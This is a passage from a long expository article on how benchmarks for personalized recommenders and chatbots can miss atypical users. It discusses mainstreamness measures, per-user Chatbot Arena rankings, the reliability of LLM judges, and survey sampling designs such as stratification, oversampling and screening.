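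|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (Zhu and Caverlee) | Average similarity to others | 0.315 | 0.206 | 0.292 | 0.457 |
| Films (Zhu and Caverlee) | Neural-network outlier detection | 0.315 | 0.209 | 0.283 | 0.483 |
| Films (Pan and colleagues) | Average similarity to others | 0.326 | 0.235 | 0.299 | 0.455 |
| Yelp (Pan and colleagues) | Average similarity to others | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.073 | 0.136 |
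| CDs and vinyl (Pan and colleagues) | Average similarity to others | 0.137 | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.160 |

On films and Yelp, the most mainstream fifth of users got recommendations about twice as good as the least mainstream fifth. In Pan and colleagues' data, a benchmark that tested only the most mainstream fifth would overestimate average quality by 39% on films, 55% on Yelp and 17% on CDs. One that tested only the middle fifth would be about right on CDs but underestimate average quality by 8% on films and 16% on Yelp. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether "typical" means most similar to everyone else or in the middle of the range from least to most mainstream.

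Pan and colleagues also compared six methods, including their own, which combines several models differently for each person. Their method had the best average on all three datasets, and it would also have ranked first on each if they had tested only the most mainstream fifth of users. But on the film dataset, it improved on the standard model by 17% for the least mainstream fifth and only 4% for the most mainstream, so a mainstream-only test would have understated its benefit. On the other two datasets, the improvement was about the same for both groups. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with simulated users had a result similar to the one for films.

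Testing only on mainstream users could also lead developers to stop training too early. In one of Pan and colleagues' training runs, the system reached its best performance for the most mainstream fifth of users after about 60 passes through the data, but took almost 300 passes to do so for the least mainstream fifth.

### Four measures of how mainstream someone is

The gap between groups is only informative if the groups contain the right people. Zhu and Caverlee tried four measures, the same kinds that Li later compared:

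- Similarity is the average overlap between a person's record and everyone else's. For each pair of people, it is the number of items both liked divided by the number that at least one of them liked.
- Local density compares how closely a person's nearest neighbors surround that person with how closely those neighbors' own neighbors surround them.
- Item popularity compares a person's record with the share of all users who liked each item.
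- Outlier detection trains a neural network to place most people near a central point, then measures each person's distance from it.

To check these measures, Zhu and Caverlee simulated 1,600 mainstream users and 400 niche users, then used each measure to pick out the 400 least mainstream people. Outlier detection did best, finding 73% of the niche users and missing 108. Item popularity found 68%, similarity 66% and density 31%. Picking people at random would have found 20%.

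Zhu and Caverlee suggest that the density measure did badly because the data had many dimensions and few recorded choices. Another likely reason is that the niche users came in two groups of 200, each with a shared taste, so they had plenty of close neighbors. Local density is better suited to finding someone like J, whose nearest neighbors are all far away, than a small community with a rare taste.

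When Zhu and Caverlee grouped the real film users by density, quality still rose from 0.222 in the least mainstream fifth to 0.467 in the most mainstream. Different measures of how mainstream users are can show a similar gap between groups even if they assign different people to each group.

The number of items someone has rated can explain part of that gap. Suppose one person likes 20 films and another likes the same 20 plus 180 more. Their similarity is only 20/200, or 0.1, even though they agree on everything the first person has rated. Two people who like 200 films each and share 100 have a similarity of 100/300, or 0.33. People with short records therefore tend to look less mainstream, whatever their taste. They also have fewer hidden items for the system to find, which tends to lower their NDCG. Comparing mainstream and niche users with equally long records would help separate the effect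 of rare taste from the effect of having few ratings.

These records also leave out dislikes. Li and colleagues describe a mainstream user as someone who shares many people's likes and dislikes. But Pan and colleagues counted every rating or review as a sign of liking, so someone who gave fifty blockbusters one star each would look very mainstream in their data.

The size of the niche group can depend heavily on the cut-off. *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) divides people by the share of popular items in their history and tries two cut-offs. In a dataset with 20 million interactions, the stricter definition of a popularity-oriented user increased the niche group from 9 people to 474, out of about 138,000. In a dataset with 6 million interactions, it increased the group from 7,672 people to 43,880, out of about 53,000. More than four fifths of the users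 in that dataset then counted as niche, so the group was hardly atypical.

Some people who prefer niche items are also highly active users. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) focus on this group in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*. A benchmark that selects the most active users could include many of them.

### When the test results define the groups

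Zhu and Caverlee criticize Li and colleagues' 2021 paper for defining niche users as people who get poor recommendations. Li later used the same circular definition.

Sorting people by their scores also guarantees a gap between the groups, even if the system serves everyone equally well. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user has 20 test choices. Chance alone would give the lowest-scoring fifth of users an average of about 67% and the highest-scoring fifth about 93%. A researcher who assumed the lowest-scoring fifth had niche tastes would mistake this gap of about 25 points for an effect of taste.

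Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, use a less circular definition that still depends on the test data. They studied 10,000 users of a streaming platform and kept the last tenth of each person's viewing for testing. They classed a person as an Explorer if nothing in that last tenth appeared in the training part of their history. The 1,761 Explorers were unusual compared with their own past, but not necessarily compared with other people.

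Sabouri and colleagues described each user to the recommender either by averaging numerical representations of everything the person had watched or by having a language model summarize the person's tastes. The averages worked better for people with habitual viewing, but the summaries gave more accurate recommendations for Explorers. A benchmark of habitual viewers would therefore favor the averages and hide the benefit that makes the summaries worth their extra cost for Explorers. For confidentiality, the paper reports only relative changes within each group, so it doesn't show whether Explorers got worse recommendations than other people.

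The Explorer label also depends on how much someone watches. Suppose half of a person's viewing is repeats, in random order. This person has a 50% chance of counting as an Explorer with one test item, but only about a 0.1% chance with ten. The Explorer group may therefore include many light viewers with ordinary habits.

### One chatbot ranking for everyone

Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, combines everyone's votes into one ranking of models, which represents an average rater. Gârbacea and colleagues compared this ranking with separate rankings for the 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes, using two methods of turning votes into rankings.

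Elo ratings come from chess. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and before each vote the formula gives model A an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A's actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores. The first win between two new models therefore raises the winner's rating by 16 points.

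The Bradley–Terry method uses the formula introduced earlier for reward models, but gives each model a single strength instead of scoring each answer. It finds the strengths that make all of a person's votes, taken together, most probable.

Gârbacea and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each person's ranking and the pooled one, using only the models that person had tried. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The average was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry, and 57% of people had a Bradley–Terry correlation below 0.1. They conclude that the pooled ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

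But much of the gap between 0.43 and 1 could be noise, because each person cast few votes relative to the number of models. People submitted 59 different queries on average, and the study included 20 models. If each query led to one vote, a model would appear in only about six of a person's votes.

Even if all 115 people had exactly the same preferences, each person's ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true one, by a rough calculation. That figure is for 59 votes per person, no ties, and true model strengths with a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, where a model 100 points stronger than another would win 64% of the time. With 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.35. With 59 votes and a standard deviation of 150 points, it would be about 0.6.

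The observed Elo average of 0.43 is therefore not far below what identical users could produce, and ties would lower the figure expected from identical users further. Individual correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.26, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2. Some people probably have different preferences, but these correlations are weak evidence of how many. The confidence interval for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, doesn't correct for noisy votes, which lower the average itself.

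Noise can't explain the Bradley–Terry result so easily, because the same votes gave a much higher correlation under Elo. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths people's ratings toward the aggregate and hides real differences. But each person's Elo ratings start equal and use only that person's votes, so their agreement with the pooled ranking must come from those votes. The Bradley–Terry figure of 0.04 may partly reflect how the calculation handles very little data, since a model that won all its comparisons, for example, has no finite best-fitting strength. This alone shouldn't remove the agreement, so the cause is unclear, but the figure is probably not a reliable estimate of how much people agree.

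Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict people's rankings from the topics and style of their queries. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry compared with giving everyone the average ratings. If this result holds up, it is better evidence that people really differ, because noise in someone's votes shouldn't be predictable from their writing. However, they measured the error on only 18 people and used the same people to choose the model's design, so the improvement is probably overstated.

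A more direct test would split each person's votes in half and make a ranking from each half. If people have stable individual preferences, their two rankings should agree with each other more than either agrees with a ranking from an equally small random sample of other people's votes. Researchers could then check whether the pooled ranking serves people with rare preferences especially badly. A low correlation alone can't identify those people, because someone with ordinary preferences and 25 noisy votes can also have a low correlation.

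### Judges who are not the user

A pooled ranking includes the user's own votes, but an evaluation judged by a language model may include no input from the user. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* tests how much this matters for a research assistant that reads papers chosen by a user, infers a profile, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it.

In tests with synthetic users, model judges preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In a preliminary study, five real users liked about 60% of each kind. The two results come from different tasks and five people is a very small sample, but these users didn't share the model judges' strong preference.

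In the main study, 21 computer science researchers brought their own papers and questions to interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. For instance, profiles overstated what someone knew, and suggestions were so specific that they would have made the report too narrow.

The study tested the four model judges mentioned earlier by grouping each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them as similar in style as possible to the disliked one. Always answering "liked" is therefore right two thirds of the time, and the judges failed to beat that rule.

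The judges may still have provided useful information even though they didn't beat that rule. A judge that caught 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged 30% of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time. It would be more useful than the rule, which never finds a problem, but still too unreliable to replace the user. Reporting how many disliked outputs each judge caught would distinguish such a judge from the rule.

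*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares human and model judgments of the same answers. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote personalized answers using facts about real chatbot users. Three annotators compared each answer with a generic one and rated 54.6% no better. The best models' personalized answers were only slightly better than generic ones on average, and some open models' were worse. Every model judge rated the personalized answers higher than the annotators did.

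Some of the judges seem to reward signs of personalization. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators' ratings hardly depended on such mentions. Models that mentioned these facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges, but this pattern is based on only five models.

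Inflating ratings is a separate problem from misordering answers. The best model judges' ratings correlated at about 0.37 with the annotators' average. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, and a fourth annotator who agreed with them to the same extent would correlate at about 0.44 with their average. The best judges were therefore not much worse than another person at ordering the answers, but they would still make personalization look more beneficial than the annotators thought it was.

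The annotators were also judging what would suit a stranger, and the study averaged their ratings. If J wanted an answer that all three annotators disliked, J's preference would never enter the data. The result is good evidence that model judges overrate personalization compared with outside readers, but it can't show whether the users would have liked the answers.

Neither study compares typical and atypical users, so poor judging in these experiments is not evidence that the judges fail mainly on unusual people. They might be equally bad for everyone. Checking this with the data from the research assistant would be difficult, because each person rated outputs about different papers and questions.

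The annotation study shows that real users aren't necessarily a diverse group. Its researchers compared facts that a model had extracted about people, and found less variety in a large collection of real conversations than in two of three synthetic datasets. Many of the real users, for example, talked only about coding. After filtering and selecting for diversity, the researchers had 5,000 real users who were more varied than those in any of the synthetic datasets.

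### High scores without personal information

Benchmarks can also reward a system for predicting what people want in general. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* that simple averages predicted Amazon ratings as accurately as personalized methods that used language models. One was the average of the user's past ratings, and another was the average of other people's ratings of the product. The average of the user's past ratings would work especially well for the generous reviewers whom Chen and colleagues left out of their test.

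To remove these effects, the researchers grouped two to four people who had bought the same product at about the same time. They subtracted each person's average rating from that person's rating of the product, then asked models to rank the people in each group by this adjusted rating. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 19 models scored between 0.02 and 0.18. A score of 0.18 means roughly 59% of pairs were in the right order. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better, but the test shows that an accurate rating prediction may depend little on personal taste.

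*Personalized RewardBench* has a similar problem. Its 2,830 questions come from real people, and each has a list of what the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered those things and another that avoided them. A reward model has to pick the first. Many reward models are 65% to 75% accurate without seeing any information about the person, and the best reaches 76%.

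The paper's explanation is that personal requirements often overlap with what most people consider a good answer. In one example, a user wanted advice about communicating with a supervisor. The preferred answer encouraged a proactive, structured conversation, while the other gave narrowly technical information. A general reward model could pick the preferred answer without knowing anything about the user.

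The benchmark's own ratings support this explanation. Human annotators gave the preferred answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, depending on the subject, and the other answers 4.30 to 4.55. The paper describes both kinds as high quality, but a general reward model could use the difference to pick the preferred answer. If general quality were enough to identify the preferred answer in half of the pairs and the model guessed on the rest, it would be right 75% of the time.

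Writing style could also help, since a simple classifier given only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" was 61% to 65% accurate. However, rewording all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so these models probably relied mainly on content.

Personal information still matters for the remaining pairs. Giving Gemini 3 Flash the user's actual list of requirements raised its accuracy to between 98% and 99%. Adding the user's past questions usually made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to infer the user's requirements from those questions worked better, and often gave higher accuracy than using no profile.

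The pairs that general reward models get wrong may be the ones where a person's wishes differ most from other people's, but the benchmark can't confirm this. Almost all its preferred answers are also excellent by general standards, so it includes few cases where someone prefers an answer that most people would consider worse. It also has only one question per person, which isn't enough to identify a user like J.

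## Sampling designs that bring atypical people into the test

Survey statisticians had to choose between typical and random cases long before benchmarks existed. In the 1920s, while preparing a new census, the Italian statistical office planned to destroy the forms from the 1921 census but keep about 15% of them for future research. Corrado Gini and his colleague Galvani kept all the forms from 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that seven averages, including the birth rate, would match those for the whole country.

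The seven averages matched well, but Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, reported that the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly. The distributions matched even less well, including those of the seven characteristics that Gini and Galvani had used. A sample can have the right average birth rate and still contain too few districts where the rate is very high or very low. Langel and Tillé (2011), in *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*, cite the statistician Frank Yates's explanation that people who deliberately match an average tend to pick units close to it, so their sample varies less than the population. Testing the user nearest each cluster center reduces variation in the same way.

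Neyman gave two more reasons for the poor result. Matching the birth rate makes the average income right only if income changes linearly with the birth rate, and when Neyman plotted all the districts, the relationship was far from linear. Also, 29 units is a small sample, however many people live in them. Neyman compared Gini and Galvani to a gambler who stakes £100 on a single even bet instead of making a hundred £1 bets, which would probably win or lose no more than £20 in total.

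Neyman instead recommended stratified random sampling, which means dividing the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each. In Italy, each of the 214 districts could have been a stratum, with about 40 communes to draw from. In a benchmark, each cluster could be a stratum from which the makers draw many people, so that no single person represents the whole cluster.

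Stratifying a sample doesn't help much if researchers then pick typical members of each stratum. Neyman criticized a Bulgarian farm survey that divided about 5,000 villages into 28 strata but favored villages whose mix of farms resembled that of the whole stratum. He pointed out that the variation between villages might be of interest, and that the sample would misrepresent it.

### Matching averages without losing the extremes

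Gini and Galvani reasonably wanted their sample to match known averages, and later statisticians found a way to do this with random sampling. Statisticians call a sample balanced if its weighted totals for certain characteristics equal the known population totals. *Efficient balanced sampling* (Deville and Tillé, 2004) introduced the cube method, which draws balanced samples while giving each person exactly the inclusion probability the designers chose.

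Suppose each of 2,000 users starts with an inclusion probability of 0.1. At each step, the algorithm randomly raises some users' probabilities and lowers others', keeping each user's probability at 0.1 on average and the weighted totals unchanged. Every step moves at least one user's probability to 1 (in the sample) or 0 (out), where it stays. An exact match may be impossible for the last few users, so the final steps only keep the totals as close as possible.

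France's national statistics institute adopted the method to choose which small municipalities to survey each year for its census. Deville and Tillé report that balanced sampling reduced the variance of estimates in several of the institute's projects by 20% to 90%, compared with simple random sampling. A benchmark maker could balance a sample on the average of people's distances from the center and the average of those distances squared. The sample would then have about the right spread, which Gini and Galvani's sample lacked.

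A simpler method is to draw random samples until one matches the averages. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, warn that this favors central units and reduces the chances of extreme ones. In the earlier example, the nine clustered users chose the list an average of 7.1 times out of ten. Suppose the makers draw random pairs of these users until a pair's average is within 2 of that figure. J chose the list only once, so even a pair made up of J and B, who chose it nine times, averages only 5. The makers would reject every pair that includes J, so J's inclusion probability would fall from 2/9 to zero.

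### Strata, random draws and weights

To use Neyman's approach, a benchmark maker needs a list of everyone the results should describe, including people an activity filter would remove. The maker sorts these people into clusters, then divides each cluster into strata by distance from its center, for example an inner half, an outer part and a tail. People like E, who have too little history to cluster, can have their own stratum.

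The maker then draws people at random within each stratum and takes a larger share of the tail than of the middle. This is called oversampling. It makes the plain average of the test scores wrong for the population, but weighting each person by one over their inclusion probability corrects this:

estimated average = sum of (score / inclusion probability) / sum of (1 / inclusion probability)

Suppose the makers again test two of the nine clustered users, but treat J as the tail and the other eight as one stratum. They always test J and draw one of the eight at random, which gives that person an inclusion probability of 1/8 and a weight of 8. J scores 25% and each of the others scores 100%. The unweighted average of the two scores is 62.5%, but the weighted average is (1 × 25% + 8 × 100%) / 9, or 91.7%, which is the true average for the nine. The test of C and F also used two people, but it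 overestimated this average and missed J.

The two people in this sample don't resemble the population, in which J is one person in nine. Tillé and Wilhelm call it misleading to think a sample must be a small copy of the population. The design instead needs to give everyone a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting can't make up for a filter that removes people like E, because they have no chance of selection and nobody in the sample represents them.

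Oversampling the tail works well only if the tail contains many of the people the makers are looking for. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculated how much it helps. Suppose 5% of users have a rare taste, the tail strata hold 10% of all users, and everyone selected takes the same test. If 20% of the tail have the taste, the tail contains two fifths of all the people who have it. The best design then samples the tail at 2.4 times the rate for everyone else, which reduces the variance of the estimate for people with the taste by only 13%. If 40% of the tail have the taste, the tail contains four fifths of the people who have it. The best design then samples the tail at six times the rate for everyone else, and the variance falls by half.

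Strata also become impractical when people differ in many ways. Dividing each of ten features into three levels gives 59,049 strata, far more than the number of test users in any benchmark. Tillé and Wilhelm describe an alternative, the local pivotal method, which repeatedly takes two similar people and randomly shifts inclusion probability from one to the other. If both start at 0.1, a coin toss raises one to 0.2 and removes the other. Two very similar people are therefore unlikely to both be chosen, so the sample spreads across the whole range of features. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1, so a benchmark maker who wants extra people from the tail has to give them higher probabilities at the start.

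### How many atypical users to test

Neyman also worked out how to divide a fixed number of test places among strata so that the estimated overall average is as precise as possible. The number of people from each stratum should be proportional to

stratum size × standard deviation of scores within the stratum

Neyman allocation samples more people from larger strata, because they affect the overall average more, and from strata with widely varying scores, because their own averages take more people to estimate. *Sample survey theory and methods* notes that the Russian statistician Tchuprow had derived this rule ten years before Neyman.

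Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall average as precisely as possible, not to show how well a system serves a minority. If scores vary equally in every stratum, each stratum gets its proportional share. A small minority gets few places even if its scores vary more, because it hardly affects the overall average. For example, if 1% of users have a rare taste and their scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 20 for everyone else, they would get three places in a test of 200.

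Suppose instead that the minority makes up 15% of users, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, for three ways of choosing 200 test users.

| Minority users tested | Majority users tested | Standard error, minority average | Standard error, overall average | Standard error, gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
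| 30 (proportional) | 170 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 140 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 (equal) | 100 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Testing equal numbers from each group almost halves the standard error for the minority and increases the overall standard error by about a fifth. Testing 60 minority users provides much of the benefit and barely reduces overall precision. With the usual 5% significance test, the proportional design has an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, while the equal design has the same chance of detecting an 8-point gap.

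Neyman advised sampling in proportion to stratum size when researchers don't know in advance what they will want to estimate, because a wrong guess about the spread of scores can make the estimates less precise. The clusters in the paper on hypernetworks discussed earlier were sampled this way. But a benchmark maker who wants to know about atypical people already knows what to estimate, so proportional sampling is no longer the natural choice.

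A random sample can also miss a small group completely. If 1% of users share a taste, a sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 300 people. Even then, the sample would include only three people with the taste on average. Their average score would have a standard error of more than 11 points, so the test might give a first hint of a failure but couldn't measure it.

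### Finding rare users when nobody knows who they are

Oversampling a rare group is easy when user records already show who belongs to it, but they usually don't. A service may know a person's age or country, for example, but not that the person dislikes lists. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) calls this a major challenge and reviews several ways to address it.

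One design is to screen many people with a cheap questionnaire and give the full test only to those who seem likely to belong to the atypical group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have a rare taste, and a questionnaire given to all 10,000 flags 80 of the 100 and 5% of everyone else. 575 people would then take the full test. If the full test costs 40 times as much as the questionnaire, the total cost equals that of 825 full tests. Giving the full test to 825 random users instead would reach only about eight people with the taste, compared with 80 through screening.

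Kalton and Anderson cite a rule of thumb that the full test should cost at least six times as much as the screen, and preferably 40 times or more. They also warn that the screen can miss rare people, whose share of those it rejects should be less than a quarter of their share of the population. The questionnaire above just meets this standard, with 20 rare people among the 9,425 it rejects (0.21%, against a limit of 0.25%). But those 20 are a fifth of everyone with the taste. If their taste is milder than that of the people the screen catches, the benchmark will exaggerate how badly the system serves the whole group.

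A more lenient screen misses fewer of the people it is meant to find but sends more unsuitable people to the full test. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deafness in children that used a lower threshold for hearing loss in home tests than in the laboratory tests that followed. Benchmark makers could also give the full test to a small random sample of the people the screen rejected. If they tested 100 of the 9,425, each would count for about 94 people, so a single rare person among them could change the estimate for the group considerably.

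Network sampling instead asks the people in a sample about others they know, such as siblings or neighbors. Someone with two siblings in separate households can enter the sample through any of the three households, so they need a third of the weight of an only child, who can enter only through their own. This method takes fewer initial contacts, but it depends on people knowing the relevant facts about each other. A woman probably knows that her brother uses a screen reader but not whether he likes formal answers. Kalton and Anderson also question whether it is ethical to collect private information about people from relatives who don't live with them.

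*Adaptive cluster sampling* (Thompson, 1989) describes a way to sample more people near each rare person found. Researchers start with a random sample. When someone in it meets a condition, such as a support rate below 40%, they add that person's neighbors, then the neighbors of any new people who also meet it, and so on. In a benchmark, neighbors could be users with similar histories. An ordinary average of everyone tested would be biased because one rare person brings in others, but Thompson gives estimators that correct for this.

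Suppose 20 of 2,000 users share a rare taste and are all connected as neighbors. A random sample of 100 includes at least one of them 64% of the time, and the adaptive design would then find all 20. Otherwise, it would find none. The design also has to test people around the edge of the group who turn out not to have the taste, and *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005) identifies these extra tests as a limit on the method's efficiency. The design is no better than a random sample at finding someone like J, who has no close neighbors.

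### Simulated users who cover the possible range

Makers of simulated users can create rare people instead of having to find them, but they must decide which people to create. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish between matching how common each kind of person is in a population and covering the range of people who could exist. They argue that matching frequencies is unsuitable for stress tests because rare users can cause critical failures but are too few to affect the match.

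Paglieri and colleagues' generator is a program that takes a short description, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", and a few characteristics that people might differ on. It first sets each persona's position on each characteristic, then has a language model write the rest of the description. To improve the program, they had the personas answer questionnaires and used six measures to score how widely the answers were spread. AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite code and keeps the best versions, then revised the program over 500 rounds.

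On ten questionnaires that played no part in this process, the personas' answers covered 82% of the possible range. The baselines covered between 44% and 73%. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire:

| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered | Personas within the human range |
|---|---|---|
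| Persona Generator | 62.9% | 98% |
| Prompt written to produce diverse personas | 54.1% | 100% |
| Personas based on US demographic statistics | 51.5% | 100% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 100% |

A separate group of real people covered 91.1% by the same measure. The generator produced more varied personas than the alternatives but still missed much of the variety among real people.

The personas also tried two imaginary products, a $140-a-week food-delivery plan with fixed delivery times and a plan for moving to London. A model listed the problems that each method's personas raised, and the researchers combined the lists. For the food plan, groups of 25 personas from the generator found 77% of the listed problems, compared with 74% for the diversity prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. For the London plan, they found 79%, compared with 74% for the diversity prompt and 54% for the personas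 based on US statistics. The generator's personas raised problems such as shared fridges with too little space and older customers who needed to order by landline. But the combined list contains only problems that at least one method found, so these figures don't show what share of real customers' problems the personas would reveal.

It is hard to tell whether an unusual persona could be a real person. Three language models each judged between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 generated personas to be realistic. One rejected persona was a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund professional, but such a student could well exist. Removing personas like this one would make the population more typical, as the checks on Doan and colleagues' persona bank probably did. A high plausibility rating can also mean that a persona is bland. In the food-delivery test, personas created from names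 alone received the highest plausibility rating, 4.96 out of 5, but found only 16% of the problems. Even when a description is plausible, the model that plays the persona may give it stereotyped preferences and so make unrealistic choices.

In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) stratify the attributes within each persona. They warn that a language model tends to produce stereotypes when it fills in the details, so they draw characteristics such as age and occupation from fixed tables. They then sort other attributes into thirds by how closely they relate to the persona's core traits, and sample from the near, middle and far thirds in a ratio of 5:3:2. This guarantees every persona some unexpected attributes, but fewer than equal sampling would.

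Researchers can use personas designed for coverage to find that a system might fail for a certain kind of person, but not to estimate how often this happens. An average over these personas doesn't clearly describe a real population, because a one-in-a-million persona counts as much as a common one. Paglieri and colleagues point out that researchers can resample the personas to match known frequencies. For rare preferences, however, someone would first have to measure those frequencies in real people.

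### A design for a chatbot benchmark

Suppose a company wants to know how well its chatbot personalizes answers for 20,000 recent users who have agreed to take part in research. It first draws 4,000 of them at random and gives each a three-minute screen with ten choices between two short answers. Everyone sees the same eight pairs, so the company can calculate each person's support rate. Two of the pairs appear twice, which helps to tell unusual preferences from random clicking.

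The makers then cluster people by their past choices and divide them into four strata. The tail consists of people who are far from the center of their cluster or have low support rates. The makers set the cutoffs for distance and support rate before running any system, and they don't use clusters produced by a method they plan to test. Within the first three strata, they sample every cluster at the same rate.

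| Stratum | People screened | People given the full test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner part of a cluster | 1,800 | 60 | 30 |
| Outer part of a cluster | 1,400 | 70 | 20 |
| Tail | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| Too little history to cluster | 400 | 50 | 8 |

Each of the 280 people selected spends two hours on the full test, making 60 choices between answers to their own requests. If the system predicts 80% of a person's choices, their score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish them from a J with a score of 25%.

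The screen takes 200 hours of people's time and the full test takes 560. Without a screen, the same 760 hours would test 380 randomly chosen people, about 38 of whom would be in the tail. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in every stratum, screening reduces the standard error for the tail from 3.2 to 2.0 points and increases the overall standard error from 1.0 to 1.5.

The screen can detect only the preferences that its eight pairs test. The makers could use generated personas to look for preferences they hadn't thought of, then add pairs that test for these in real people. They would leave the personas out of the weighted average.

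Some people will refuse the full test, and those in the tail may refuse more often. If only 50 of the 100 people selected from the tail take part, the benchmark's makers can double each participant's weight from 4 to 8, but this assumes that the people who refused would have had similar scores. The makers should therefore record refusals separately for each stratum. They should also publish each person's stratum and weight, since other researchers can't calculate a correct average without them.

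## Reporting results so that failures on atypical people show

Even a benchmark with a well-designed sample can hide J's score in an average. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning use several measures that can reveal low scores.

### Five measures and three systems

In the earlier example, the system that always predicts a list scores 100% on eight users, 75% on user E and 25% on user J. Below, a(u) is user u's score, s(u) is that user's support rate, and m is the average of all N scores.

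- The worst-group score is the lowest group average, min over groups g of (average of a(u) in g), for groups that researchers fix in advance.
- The tail average is the average over the worst-served fraction α of people, (sum of the αN lowest scores) / αN. In finance, the same calculation applied to losses is called conditional value at risk.
- The slope of accuracy on support rate comes from fitting a straight line to the scores. It equals the sum of (s(u) − average s)(a(u) − m), divided by the sum of (s(u) − average s)².
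- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by m.
- The Gini index is the sum of |a(u) − a(v)| over all ordered pairs of users, divided by 2N²m. It is 0 when all scores are equal.

The table compares the list system with two invented ones. The reshuffled system has the same ten scores, but A gets the 25%, B gets the 75%, and everyone else, including E and J, gets 100%. The uniform system scores 25% on every user. The worst-group score divides users into those with a support rate below 50%, which is only J, and everyone else.

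| Measure | List system | Reshuffled system | Uniform system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Worst-group score | 25% | 89% | 25% |
| Tail average (worst-served fifth) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Slope on support rate | 1.24 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The worst-group score shows J's problem only because the groups separate J from the others. If the groups were the two k-means clusters, the worst-group score would be 85%. It also doesn't show A's low score under the reshuffled system, because A is in a group of nine.

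The tail average reflects low scores no matter who has them, so it can't show whether they are related to unusual taste. It is 50% for both the list system and the reshuffled one, but the slope distinguishes the two. Under the list system, accuracy falls by about 12 points for every 10-point drop in support rate. A straight line can still miss a failure that affects only people with moderate support rates, and here the slope depends largely on J alone.

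The coefficient of variation and the Gini index measure only inequality. The uniform system scores perfectly on both, although it serves J no better than the list system and serves everyone else worse. Both measures are therefore misleading when reported without the average.

In this example, the support rates and scores come from the same four choices, but a real benchmark should calculate them from different choices. Otherwise, one careless click can lower both a person's support rate and their score, which makes the slope steeper even if taste has no effect.

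### Worst cases without named groups

Researchers often don't know in advance which groups a system serves badly. They can't simply search every possible group, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on some group, as *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) points out. In the example, J's first three choices and E's first one would form such a group.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid this problem with two restrictions. A group must make up at least a fraction α of the population, and only characteristics that the researchers choose, called Z, can define it. If μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with characteristics Z, the worst average loss in any such group is

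min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

The best η is the cutoff that separates the fraction α of people with the highest expected loss from everyone else, so the result is the average of μ(Z) over that fraction. For the list system, with α at 0.2 and each user treated separately, the cutoff is a loss of 0.25. The formula gives 0.25 + (0.1 × 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5, which matches the 50% in the table.

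The method covers combinations of characteristics without anyone having to list them. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia found that a model's errors varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either one alone. But the choice of characteristics still matters. If Z were only age, the calculation would average J's failure with the scores of everyone else of J's age. A chatbot benchmark could use support rate, distance from the cluster center and length of history for Z.

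Researchers can also set a minimum acceptable score and calculate how large a group must be to guarantee that score. If the minimum is 75%, the list system passes for every group of four or more of the ten users. A good system would pass for much smaller groups, and a guarantee for groups of four doesn't protect J.

### Who gains from personalization

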